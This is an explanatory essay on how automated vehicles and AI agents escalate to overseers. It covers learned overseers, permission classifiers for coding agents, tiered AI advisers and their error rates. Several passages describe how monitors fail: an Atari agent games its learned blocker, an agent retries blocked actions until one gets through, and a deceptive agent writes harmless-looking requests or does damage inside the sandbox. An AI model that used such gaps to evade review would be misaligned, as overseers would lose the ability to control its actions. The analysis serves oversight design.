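In June 2026, the same UN forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle security software vendor, says the rules distinguish systems that need a person to take over on request from systems that don't. If that person doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a safe, controlled state. In negotiation records included in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced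 in the draft*, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on companies' safety management and on monitoring cars in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This gives manufacturers more freedom and makes it more important to find out what happens when their cars stop.

### When stopping isn't safe

A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle brings itself to when it can't go on and no help has come. The UN's new rules call it a "mitigated risk condition", which is more accurate, since the car has reduced the risk as far as it can but some may remain.

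The most common hard case is a stop in a live traffic lane. Regulation 157 lets a car stop in its own lane if it can't reach anywhere better, and it allows speeds above 60 km/h only for cars that can change lanes during the manoeuvre. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, proposed guidance for the new rules also lists stopping in the lane as a possible end state, alongside the hard shoulder and the nearest parking space. SAE's *ADS* (April 2026) noted that the draft rules didn't require companies to report a car that had stopped in an unsafe place. If so, a regulator could see a record with no failures even though cars had stopped in fast traffic.

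Stopping on a railway crossing is worse than almost anything else the car could do, and driving 20 metres further would remove the danger, so a rule to stop wherever the car is would fail. The car needs a list of places where it must not stop. It has to ask any questions before it reaches a crossing, and it shouldn't enter until it knows it can get off the other side.

A self-driving car that stops in front of an ambulance may be safe for its passengers while a patient elsewhere gets worse. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) found that in many of the incidents it examined, emergency workers had to call for remote help or disable the self-driving system by hand when they had more urgent things to do.

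A stopped vehicle therefore still needs help, within a new time budget that might be seconds on a railway line, minutes in front of an ambulance and hours in a quiet car park. Simple rules already exist for the easy end of this range. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), a car that parks itself at no more than 30 km/h goes straight to the minimal risk condition if it detects misuse or damage.

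### What a waiting software agent can do

A coding agent can usually stop safely while it waits for an answer, because the work is just left undone. But if it pauses halfway through a database migration, customers may be unable to log in until somebody answers. For a task like this, the agent should ask before the first step or be able to undo the steps it has taken.

When stopping is safe, the best thing to do depends on how long the answer will take. Suppose one of the company's agents must choose between two database layouts and is 80% sure the engineers prefer the first. It has four options.

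- It can stop and wait.
- It can do other work on the ticket. There are 30 minutes of work that don't depend on the answer, and switching to it and back takes 5 minutes.
- It can wait ten minutes and then use the first layout by default. If that is wrong, redoing the work takes an hour.
- It can ask an hour before it needs the answer. Half of the questions it asks that early turn out to be unnecessary, so each useful one takes an extra six minutes of an engineer's time.

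The table shows the minutes lost, counting the agent's delay and the engineer's time equally.

| What the agent does | Answer takes 3 minutes | 20 minutes | 45 minutes | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops and waits | 3 | 20 | 45 | 480 |
| Does other work | 5 | 5 | 20 | 455 |
| Uses the default after 10 minutes | 3 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Asks an hour earlier | 6 | 6 | 6 | 426 |

The agent should wait if it expects an answer within 5 minutes, and do other work if it expects one within about half an hour. It should ask earlier if it expects a delay of roughly 31 to 76 minutes, and use the default if it expects a longer one. It can also ask an hour early and use the default if no reply arrives in time. It then loses only 18 minutes to an eight-hour delay.

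Choosing by the average delay can be a serious mistake, for the same reason that an average takeover time makes a poor budget. Suppose engineers answer nine questions in ten within 3 minutes, and the tenth after 8 hours because they have gone home. Asking earlier loses 48 minutes on average, while the ten-minute default loses about 5, because the default takes effect only on the rare long waits. Yet the average delay is 51 minutes, which makes asking earlier look best.

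Whether a default is safe depends on the action it triggers. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to delete an old table, it is again 80% sure, and restoring a table that somebody needed takes 100 hours. Deleting it after ten minutes of silence would lose 1,210 minutes on average, far more than waiting overnight. The agent should treat a timeout as a refusal for actions like this, so it should leave the table alone and report that it did so.

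Before that point, the agent can borrow the second step of Regulation 157 and make the request harder to miss, for example by sending it to another engineer. A timeout will probably also affect how quickly people answer. Drivers took longer to respond when they were given more time, and engineers who know that an agent will sensibly proceed without them may stop answering. That does little harm if the default is usually right and easy to reverse, but nobody is then checking the cases where it is wrong.

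An approval can also go out of date. If an agent asks at night to delete a folder and an engineer approves the request in the morning, the approval is based on the folder as it was last night, and another agent may have started using it since. The agent should record the facts its request relied on, such as when the folder was last opened, and check them again before acting. If they have changed, it needs to ask again.

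## Predicting the overseer's answer

A learned overseer is a model trained to predict what the human overseer would answer. When it can predict the answer, the agent doesn't have to wait overnight for the human. The company could build a learned overseer in four steps.

1. Engineers answer the agents' questions as usual, and the company records every question and answer.
2. The company trains a model on these records.
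3. The model answers the questions it is confident about.
4. Engineers answer the rest, and their answers go into the next round of training.

Engineers also have to audit the model by answering some of its questions themselves and comparing the results. The total human time is therefore

time = t × [ L + p × N + a × (1 − p) × N ],

where t is the time per answer, L the number of answers used for training, N the number of later questions, p the share passed on to a person, and a the share of the model's answers that engineers audit.

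The company's 60 agents ask 24,000 questions in a working year of 200 days, which take engineers 2,400 hours to answer. Suppose the first 2,000 answers are enough to train the model, which then passes 20% of the remaining questions to engineers, and they audit 5% of its answers. The engineers spend 728 hours in total, with 200 on the training answers, 440 on the questions passed to them and 88 on audits. After training, an average question takes 24% as much human time as before, so the same staff could support about four times as many agents. A larger fleet doesn't need more training answers, but it sends more questions to people, so staff time still limits its size.

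### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) is an early demonstration of predicting the overseer's decisions. A person watched an agent learn an Atari game, which was slowed down so that the person could keep up. When the agent chose an action that would cause a "catastrophe", the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. After about four hours, the researchers trained an image classifier, the Blocker, on the person's decisions. The Blocker then took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, with the game at full speed.

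The researchers chose catastrophes that a person could avert at the last moment. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents with the Blocker caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

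Road Runner was harder because an agent can earn more points by dying at a precise moment and repeating part of the first level than by moving on to the second. The first Blocker prevented the usual version of this trick. But after 16 million frames, the agent began running along the top of the screen to the far corner and waiting for the Coyote to kill it there. The Blocker had probably seen few images like that, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight.

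The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training labels. The retrained version cut the death rate by a factor of 20, to one death per 10,000 frames, which was 50 times lower than with no oversight.

They also worked out how much human time the method takes:

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time per label, N the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see, and ρ the number of observations for each catastrophe. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours. An agent that had already learned to avoid the forbidden zone would attempt it only about once in 100,000 frames, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. A safer agent therefore makes its overseer harder to train.

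### Learning what people prefer

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, predicted a different kind of answer. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which behaviour they preferred. A model learned to give each moment a reward r̂ that would explain these choices, using

P(clip 1 preferred) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)),

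where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of r̂ over each clip. If R₁ is higher by 1, the model predicts that people will choose the first clip 73% of the time. The agent trained on the predicted rewards, so people gave feedback on less than 1% of its interactions.

Each comparison took three to five seconds, and the experiments needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. With 700 comparisons, agents on simulated robotics tasks nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons, results on Atari games were mixed, and in Q*bert the agent never got past the first level. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour, without a hand-written reward.

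People gave most of their feedback early but continued throughout training. The planned number of comparisons per step fell in inverse proportion to the steps completed, which satisfies a budget that requires a falling query rate. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, agents sometimes learned bizarre behaviour. One Pong agent, whose reward model had been trained only on a beginner's clumsy play, learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept up endless volleys. The Blocker had the same weakness because the person who trained it left after a few hours.

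### Stretching a budget of advice

A model that predicts the overseer's answers can also help an agent get more use from a fixed budget of teacher advice. In *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2021), the student trained a model on the teacher's answers and reused its predictions. The teacher, a program, gave advice on the first 10,000 of three million steps. After that, the student followed the model in about half of its games, and only when the model was confident and the student would otherwise have tried a random move.

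| Game | Times advice was reused | Share that matched the teacher | Score with no advice | Score with advice used once | Score with advice reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 67,198 | 54% | 1,022 | 1,096 | 1,113 |
| Freeway | 104,770 | 85% | 26.9 | 30.4 | 31.3 |
| Pong | 72,581 | 68% | −2.8 | 6.7 | 13.4 |

An imitation of the overseer that is right 54% of the time can still help here because it replaces a random move, but it would be useless for deciding which database tables to delete.

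*Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2021), a follow-up by the same researchers, also used the model to decide when to ask. The student requested advice only in states where the model was unsure, with a budget of 25,000 requests over five million steps. It reused the advice between 240,000 and 895,000 times, depending on the game, and matched the teacher 74% to 95% of the time. In Q*bert, the student scored 2,278 points when it used advice only once, compared with 3,155 with no advice and 3,814 with the full method. In Pong, though, asking at random did almost as well as the full method.

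In robotics, *UniIntervene++* (2026) builds on these ideas. An agent learns when to interrupt a robot, what correction to make and when to hand back control, and a person can still take over as a last resort.

### Classifiers that approve for the user

This idea is mainly used today in coding agents, where a model answers permission requests for the user. These classifiers loosely resemble the Blocker, but the developer mostly gives a general language model written instructions about what a user would want, instead of training a model on one person's recorded answers.

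Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code checks only actions that could do real damage, so the agent can read files and edit code inside the project without a check. For other actions, a fast filter gives a one-word verdict, and if the verdict is to block, the model reasons through the case before deciding. The filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. The second stage cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

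In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had permitted the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests models' judgement of permission by giving them the same operation with different authorisations. Three models got both cases right in 4, 20 and 23 of 24 linked pairs, so the choice of model matters a lot.

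Designers disagree about how much to show the classifier. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also withholds tool outputs, which may contain an attacker's instructions. Showing the classifier both made it worse at catching overeager actions. The approver in *"Shall We Approve?"* (2026) instead gets truncated tool outputs and a report of what the command did, with instructions to treat it all as evidence. The system keeps the command's effects only if the approver allows them. Seeing the effects could help the approver catch a command that looks harmless and isn't, such as one to delete a folder named "~", which can delete the home directory instead.

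OpenAI's version, Auto-review, approves or refuses requests to act outside the sandbox, the restricted area where its agent Codex may work freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical breakdown of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four refusals and asked the user after the other three, so the user faced 3 requests instead of 720.

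The user can overrule a refusal. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the user's approval covers one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse the retry if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

The table gives the measured error rates, including those of a model by Wu and colleagues that predicts individual users' decisions.

| Classifier and test | Approved, but should have been blocked | Blocked, but should have been approved |
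|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real actions by staff's agents | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, planted commands | 11% of 1,053 | not reported |
| OpenAI, invented overeager actions and real staff traffic | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Wu and colleagues, requests for personal data | 15.2% | 14.8% |

The 17% figure is based on nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The planted commands come from the experiment in which paid testers caught only 13.6% of them. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline over a session. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had let through.

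People do better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action blocked about six percentage points more of those seven than an automated reviewer did, a difference that could be due to chance. They had little time to tire, since they made only 18 decisions about emails and purchases. A classifier's advantage is probably greatest in long sessions full of technical commands, which is where Anthropic measured it.

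Claude Code now starts in automatic mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Predicting one person's answers

Two engineers may want different things from the same agent, and a general classifier can't account for that. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an AI assistant could share with which tools. Their predictor gives a language model the user's past decisions, along with predictions based on people who made similar choices.

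The model was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time on the 25.9% of requests it was most confident about. If it answered only those requests, the user would have to decide the other three quarters. If the company's model did no better, engineers would still answer 89 of their 120 daily questions.

Without any past decisions from the user, accuracy was 66.9%, slightly below the 69% that approving every request would have achieved. Decisions from one to four earlier conversations raised accuracy to 77.7%. Accuracy averaged 97.6% for the most predictable fifth of users and 69.7% for the least predictable fifth. It was 49% for one person who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others.

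The researchers also trained and tested only on decisions that people marked as "always" or "never" share. The figures leave out cases where someone would want to be asked each time, which are probably the hardest to predict.

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent whose model of the developer changes after every approval or refusal. A small classifier scores each proposed action on 13 features, such as the size of the change and how often the developer refused similar ones. High-scoring actions go ahead silently, those with middle scores go ahead but appear in a summary, and low-scoring ones wait for the developer. Fixed rules, such as never touching a certain folder, override the score.

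In a small test, the researchers trained Hedwig on invented decisions by a cautious developer and a permissive one, then had it carry out 11 changes to files. Another model judged that four of the changes needed a check for the cautious developer. Hedwig asked about all four and two others, while Claude Code, given the same preferences as written instructions, asked about only two of the four. The permissive developer needed no checks, but Hedwig still asked four times, while Claude Code never asked.

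### How many audits it takes

Suppose the company's model starts out giving wrong answers 1% of the time, and the engineers want to know if this rises to 2%. If they audit 1,000 randomly chosen answers, they should find about 10 errors at the old rate and 20 at the new one. Both counts vary by chance, so they need a threshold. If they raise the alarm at 16 or more errors, they will have a false alarm about 5% of the time and detect a doubling about 84% of the time.

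At six minutes each, the 1,000 audits needed to detect a doubling of the error rate would take 100 hours. The model answers 96 questions a day, so auditing 5% of them, as in the earlier budget, means about five audits a day, and the engineers would need 208 working days to reach 1,000. To detect the doubling within a month, they would have to audit half of the model's answers.

Large fleets can finish the needed audits sooner, because the number needed depends on the error rates and not on the number of questions. With 100 times as many questions, auditing the same 5% would produce 1,000 audits in about two days.

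Dangerous requests are harder to audit. Suppose 1% of requests are dangerous and the model goes from approving 10% of them to approving 20%. Wrong approvals then rise from 0.1% to 0.2% of all requests, and detecting this takes about 10,000 random audits, or 1,000 hours. If the engineers instead planted 100 requests they know to be dangerous, they would catch the change 87% of the time with the same threshold of 16 errors. But planted requests only test for dangers that somebody has thought of, so the company still needs some random audits.

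The auditors also make mistakes. If they are right 94% of the time, most of their disagreements with a 99% accurate model will be their own errors. They would then need roughly 6,000 audits instead of 1,000. Having a second engineer check only the disagreements, about 70 in every 1,000 audits, would take much less time.

### Too few dangerous examples

Dangerous actions matter most but are the least common cases in the training data. Anthropic had 10,000 ordinary actions to test its classifier on but only 52 real overeager ones, because one can be collected only when the agent attempts something dangerous and a person notices. Trębacz and colleagues also say that OpenAI's traffic contains too few dangerous cases, so they test on invented ones.

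Saunders and colleagues suggest reducing ρ by using agents that deliberately seek out catastrophes, ideally in a simulation. Designers can also set the threshold so that the model blocks whenever there is doubt, as the Blocker did. This works if false alarms are tolerable, but Anthropic uses a second stage because too many would interrupt the work. A fixed rule that sends the few irreversible actions to a person doesn't need any examples.

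### An agent that changes

The Road Runner agent found its trick because it kept learning after the Blocker had stopped. A coding agent doesn't usually learn during a session, but a new version can behave differently from the one whose requests trained the overseer. An agent can also try again after a refusal. Claude Code returns control to the user after three blocks in a row. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent that tried three versions of a dangerous action would succeed 43% of the time. The real figure should be lower, because the agent is told to look for a safer approach and similar attempts tend to get the same response.

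Christiano and colleagues' remedy was to keep collecting answers as the agent changed, and the company could do the same by raising the audit rate whenever it installs a new model. This helps with gradual change but much less with deliberate deception. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never checks. They recommend separate monitoring to catch such deception.

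### Copied mistakes

A model that imitates people will also imitate their errors. In Yan's study, one group set standing rules in advance and chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140. In this group, the agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond the user's request, and people had approved 133 of them when asked. A model trained on those approvals would learn that such actions are fine.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that those who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily look closely at the actions they approve, so their approvals may not be better data. Developers who gave agents more freedom also approved more actions without close review.

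Reviewers' random mistakes do less harm than their consistent ones. Christiano and colleagues' model assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, so a single odd answer has little effect on it. The model can't correct for a reviewer who approves everything, and neither can an audit by the same reviewer, who will agree with the model. The company should train on answers that engineers took time over. In Road Runner, the 20 minutes that Saunders and colleagues spent correcting labels helped more than the Blocker's original hours of supervision did on their own.

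A fair comparison is between the model and the engineer who would otherwise answer, even if that engineer is tired. A model that copies an engineer's morning judgement could do better than the same engineer in the afternoon.

### An overseer out of practice

If the company's agents needed help as rarely as OpenAI's, their 30,000 actions a day would produce about nine questions for three engineers. Those would be the most unusual cases of the day, and the engineers would have handled few ordinary ones to compare them with. Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of their own code, almost as many as worried about subtle bugs.

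Audits can also give engineers practice, particularly if they answer before seeing the model's answer, but five audits a day among three people isn't much. The company could send engineers more routine questions than the audits require, but each one would use time the model was supposed to save.

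## Asking other AI models before asking a person

When no engineer is free, an agent can ask another AI model. In tiered escalation, a request goes first to a cheap model, then to a stronger one, and then to a person. Each level, called an escalation tier, either answers the request or passes it on.

An adviser gives its own judgement instead of predicting what particular people would answer, as a learned overseer does. It therefore needs no recorded answers and can be right where the engineers tend to be wrong. But its advice can't reflect which of two database layouts the company prefers unless somebody has written that down.

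Researchers call a chain of models a cascade. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) distinguishes cascading from routing, where a system picks one model for each request before any model answers.

### What a chain costs and how often it errs

For two models, *Language Model Cascades* (2024) gives the average cost as the first model's cost plus the second's, multiplied by the share of requests passed on. Adding a person at the end gives

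cost = N × (c₁ + e₁ × c₂ + e₁ × e₂ × c₃),

where N is the number of requests, each c is the cost of one answer at that tier, e₁ is the share that the first adviser passes on, and e₂ is the share of those that the second passes on.

Suppose the company's agents make 1,000 requests. The first adviser looks at all of them for 2 cents each and passes on 200. The stronger model looks at those for 50 cents each and passes 40 to an engineer, who spends six minutes on each request, at a cost of 5 dollars. The total is 20 + 100 + 200 = 320 dollars and 4 hours of engineers' time, compared with 5,000 dollars and 100 hours if engineers answered everything.

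The real saving is probably smaller, because the 40 requests are the hardest. If each takes an engineer 15 minutes, the total rises to 620 dollars. These requests still have to wait for a person.

No person sees the other 960 requests. If the first adviser is wrong on 2% of the 800 it answers and the stronger model is wrong on 5% of its 160, they give 16 + 8 = 24 wrong answers. Engineers who are right 94% of the time would give 60 wrong answers if they answered all 1,000 requests, so the chain could be cheaper and more accurate. But with error rates of 5% and 10%, the advisers would give 56 wrong answers, and the company couldn't tell from its bill that they had become less accurate.

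Compared with asking engineers who never make mistakes, the chain saves 4,680 dollars and adds 24 errors. It is worth using only if an error costs less than 195 dollars on average. That is plausible for questions about code style, but not for questions about deleting customer data.

A second tier can also undo correct decisions by the first, as happened in Anthropic's two-stage check on Claude Code. In a further Anthropic test on 1,000 invented attempts to leak data, the first stage missed 1.8% and the two stages together missed 5.7% (gu-log, 2026), so the second stage let through about 4% of the attempts the first had caught.

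### When to pass a request up

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give a simple rule for the last step before a person. If a person's answer costs c_ℓ, a mistake costs c_w, and the person is always right, the agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below

1 − c_ℓ / c_w.

With a 5-dollar answer and a 20-dollar mistake, the threshold is 75%. With a 500-dollar mistake, it is 99%.

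The researchers tested whether eight language models follow such a rule, using records of hotel bookings, loan applications, film ratings and Wikipedia comments. Each model received a hint that included the accuracy of a simple prediction rule, made its own prediction, and chose whether to act on that prediction or escalate. The accuracy at which a model escalated half the time ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B, which would have escalated most of the time even with a perfect hint. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. Without the hint, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of comparisons.

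Telling the small model Qwen3.5-9B that a mistake was four times as bad as escalating raised its rate of correct choices only from 62% to 64%. Also letting it reason at length raised the rate to 79%, and training it on worked calculations raised it to 100%, even on film ratings, which were not in its training data. But a hint in the prompt had given it the accuracy figure to use in the calculation. Without the hint, it made up a figure and chose correctly about 84% of the time.

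In the middle of a chain, the next tier can also be wrong, so the value of passing a request up depends on how much doing so raises the chance of a right answer, compared with the expected cost of all the tiers above. Bouchard (2026) proves in *Is Escalation Worth It?* that when thresholds make the best use of a fixed budget, the ratio of that gain to that cost is normally the same at every tier.

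Suppose sending one more borderline request to the stronger model raises the chance of a right answer by 3 percentage points. The model costs 50 cents, and one in five of these requests goes on to an engineer, who costs 5 dollars, so the average cost is 1.50 dollars and the gain is 2 points per dollar. Suppose also that sending one more request from the stronger model to an engineer gains 20 points for 5 dollars, or 4 points per dollar. The company should then send fewer requests to the stronger model and more from there to engineers. On average, sending ten fewer requests to the model saves 15 dollars and loses 0.3 right answers, while sending three more to engineers costs 15 dollars and gains 0.6.

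The tiers' confidence thresholds have to be set together because changing one changes which requests reach the next tier. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) models how the tiers' confidence scores depend on one another and then searches for all the thresholds at once. With about 300 labelled examples, this method beat the usual search methods by up to 7.2%, and it helped more in longer chains.

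### Whether chains of models work

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) built an early cascade out of commercial language models. In one test, the system had to tell from news headlines which way the gold price was moving. A small separate model scored the reliability of each answer. The system accepted an answer from the cheap model GPT-J if it scored above 0.96. Otherwise it tried a second cheap model, J1-L, and accepted that answer if it scored above 0.37. GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, answered the rest. The system chose the order of the models and the thresholds together, to fit a budget of one fifth the cost of using GPT-4 alone. It was 1.5% more accurate than GPT-4, because a cheap model was sometimes right where GPT-4 was wrong.

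Cascades of more than two models add little. Bouchard tested cascades drawn from eight models, with nine ways of scoring confidence, on five sets of questions. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model for the same money. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and at most 0.43 points in the others. In simulations, a third model helped on four of the five sets if the confidence scores were very good and reflected only whether the current model was right. The gain disappeared when the scores also reflected how hard the question was for every model, because the cascade then sent later models many questions that they also got wrong.

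If models struggle with the same questions, a small one can sometimes predict that a large one would abstain too. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) gives each model two confidence thresholds. If a model's confidence falls between them, it passes the question to the next model, and if it falls below the lower one, the whole cascade abstains. Compared with letting only the last model abstain, this increased abstentions by 4.1% on average, but cut costs by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%.

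In the company's chain, abstaining early would mean sending a request straight to an engineer. That saves the stronger model's 50 cents but risks wasting 5 dollars. On cost alone, it pays only if the first adviser is more than 90% sure that the stronger model would pass the request on anyway.

Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied a chain that ends with a person. A small model answers first, a larger one answers if the small one lacks confidence, and the question goes to an expert if the models are too uncertain. The system chooses its thresholds to minimize

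P(error without abstaining) + λ_c × (average computing cost) + λ_a × P(abstaining).

The researchers set λ_a to 0.1, so ten questions to the expert counted as much as one error. The system adjusted its thresholds as the expert's answers came in. Over 1,000 questions, its total loss was lower than either model's alone (with the option to abstain) on two school science question sets and one medical set. It showed no clear gain on a second medical set, probably because the confidence estimates were poor.

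The "expert" was the answer key, so the experiment did not account for human error or fatigue. The system also learned only from questions it had abstained on, so it got no feedback on its confident mistakes.

### Tiers of AI doctors

In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) modelled their system on a hospital. Language models play roles such as nurse, physician and specialist, with up to three agents in the first tier, two in the second and one in the third. A case moves up if any agent in a tier recommends escalating it or the tier agrees to do so, but the next tier can send it back. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system beat every alternative on four of five medical safety tests, by up to 8.2 points.

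Removing the first tier lowered the safety score most, though this removed three agents instead of one. Putting the strongest models in the first tier worked almost as well as using them everywhere, while putting the weakest there did worse. This goes against the usual advice to start with cheap models. A mistake the first tier misses never reaches the other tiers, and in the company's example the cheap adviser gives 16 of the 24 wrong answers.

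The system's requests for a human were associated with high confidence. The agents were often more than 90% sure of their assessment but considered the case high-risk. Their instructions told them to escalate high-risk cases, which partly explains the association.

Six doctors then reviewed 20 triage cases. With their feedback, the system's accuracy rose from 40% to 60% (8 cases to 12). But human reviewers at the top tier are not perfectly reliable either. The doctors agreed moderately on whether human oversight had been necessary (0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement), but not at all on whether the system had dealt with the safety risks.

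### Cheaper agents that consult stronger ones

In 2026, Anthropic turned the idea into a product in which a cheaper model, such as Sonnet or Haiku, does the whole task and consults a stronger one, such as Opus, when it needs guidance. The stronger model reads the full record of the work and returns a plan or a correction, typically 400 to 700 tokens (word fragments) long. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) proposes a similar saving by paying the strong model for hints instead of the complete answer that an ordinary cascade buys each time.

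According to Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), Sonnet 4.6 with an Opus adviser solved 2.7 percentage points more programming problems than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less per task. Sonnet used extended reasoning only when it worked alone, so the adviser may not account for the whole difference in cost. On difficult web searches, Haiku's score rose from 19.7% to 41.2% with an adviser. Haiku with an adviser still scored 29% below Sonnet alone, but cost 85% less.

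Developers can set a query budget by capping the number of consultations. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Advisor tool*, the agent continues without advice if it reaches the cap or the adviser is unavailable. Continuing is reasonable when the agent wanted help with a design, but not when it needed permission to delete a table.

The cheaper model also has to recognise when it needs help. Reminding Haiku 4.5 to consult its adviser raised its success rate by about 7 points, but the same reminder made no difference for Sonnet. When an agent would normally have waited until its seventh turn or later to consult the adviser, a reminder before its second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points, probably because the adviser had too little information. For coding, Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* suggests, for example, consulting the adviser before the agent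 commits to an approach, when the same error keeps coming back, and before it declares the task finished.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) tested a small coding model that handed the whole task to a larger one as soon as it predicted it would fail. At equal cost, this worked better than checking the finished answer and then deciding whether to hand over the task. The small model's estimate of its chance of success also became more accurate as it wrote. The test used only one pair of models, both small.

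### AI mentors

An AI model could also take over the mentor's role permanently. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent learns to earn at least as much reward as its mentor, even if the mentor is far from optimal. The paper describes a human mentor as only "one motivating possibility". Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that more powerful or adventurous mentors may help their own agent, if formal verification (a mathematical proof of how a program behaves) can show that those mentors are safe.

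An AI mentor is attractive because it can answer far more questions than a person. Plaut and colleagues' improved algorithm asks about 32,000 questions in a million steps in the simplest case, ignoring constants. Engineers taking six minutes per answer would need 3,200 hours and cost 160,000 dollars, while a model at 50 cents per answer would cost 16,000 dollars.

But these guarantees only compare the agent with its mentor, so an agent with a dangerous mentor can be just as dangerous. Plaut and colleagues have in mind mentors whom people already have some reason to trust, such as a doctor who oversees AI surgeons or a backup driver in an autonomous car. Ebtekar and Cohen's condition is therefore essential, but it is hard for a large neural network to meet. A more modest option is again tiered escalation, in which the AI mentor answers routine questions and passes the rest to a person.

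### When advisers share blind spots

The main objection to all of these arrangements is that similarly built advisers make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose two advisers answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no requests, each gets 50 wrong, and a request goes to an engineer only if they disagree.

| | Errors are independent | Second adviser repeats half of the first one's errors |
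|---|---|---|
| Both right | 902.5 | 925 |
| They disagree, and an engineer decides | 95 | 50 |
| Both wrong, and nobody notices | 2.5 | 25 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 0.3% | 2.6% |

With correlated errors, ten times as many mistakes get through. The system still looks better, because the advisers agree on 95% of requests instead of 90.5% and engineers get about half as many questions. A company that judged its advisers by how often they agreed would choose the worse pair.

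Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, the rates were 42% and 13%. Agreement above the random rate is to be expected, because people and models alike pick some wrong answers more often than others. The figures also don't measure how often two models are wrong together, which the table depends on.

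*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) gives evidence that models tend to fail on the same questions. All 37 models tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. If each model had independently got 60% of the questions wrong, the expected number missed by all of them would be far below one. Some of the 160 may have faulty answer keys, but a company's requests can be misleading too.

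A stronger model is also an unreliable judge of a weaker one. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overrated less accurate models because they marked shared mistakes as correct. Suppose the first adviser is wrong on 100 requests in 1,000 and the stronger model is wrong on 40, with both giving the same wrong answer on 30. The stronger model would flag 70 of the first adviser's errors and 10 of its correct answers, so the company would estimate its error rate at 8% when it is actually 10%.

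### Reducing the overlap

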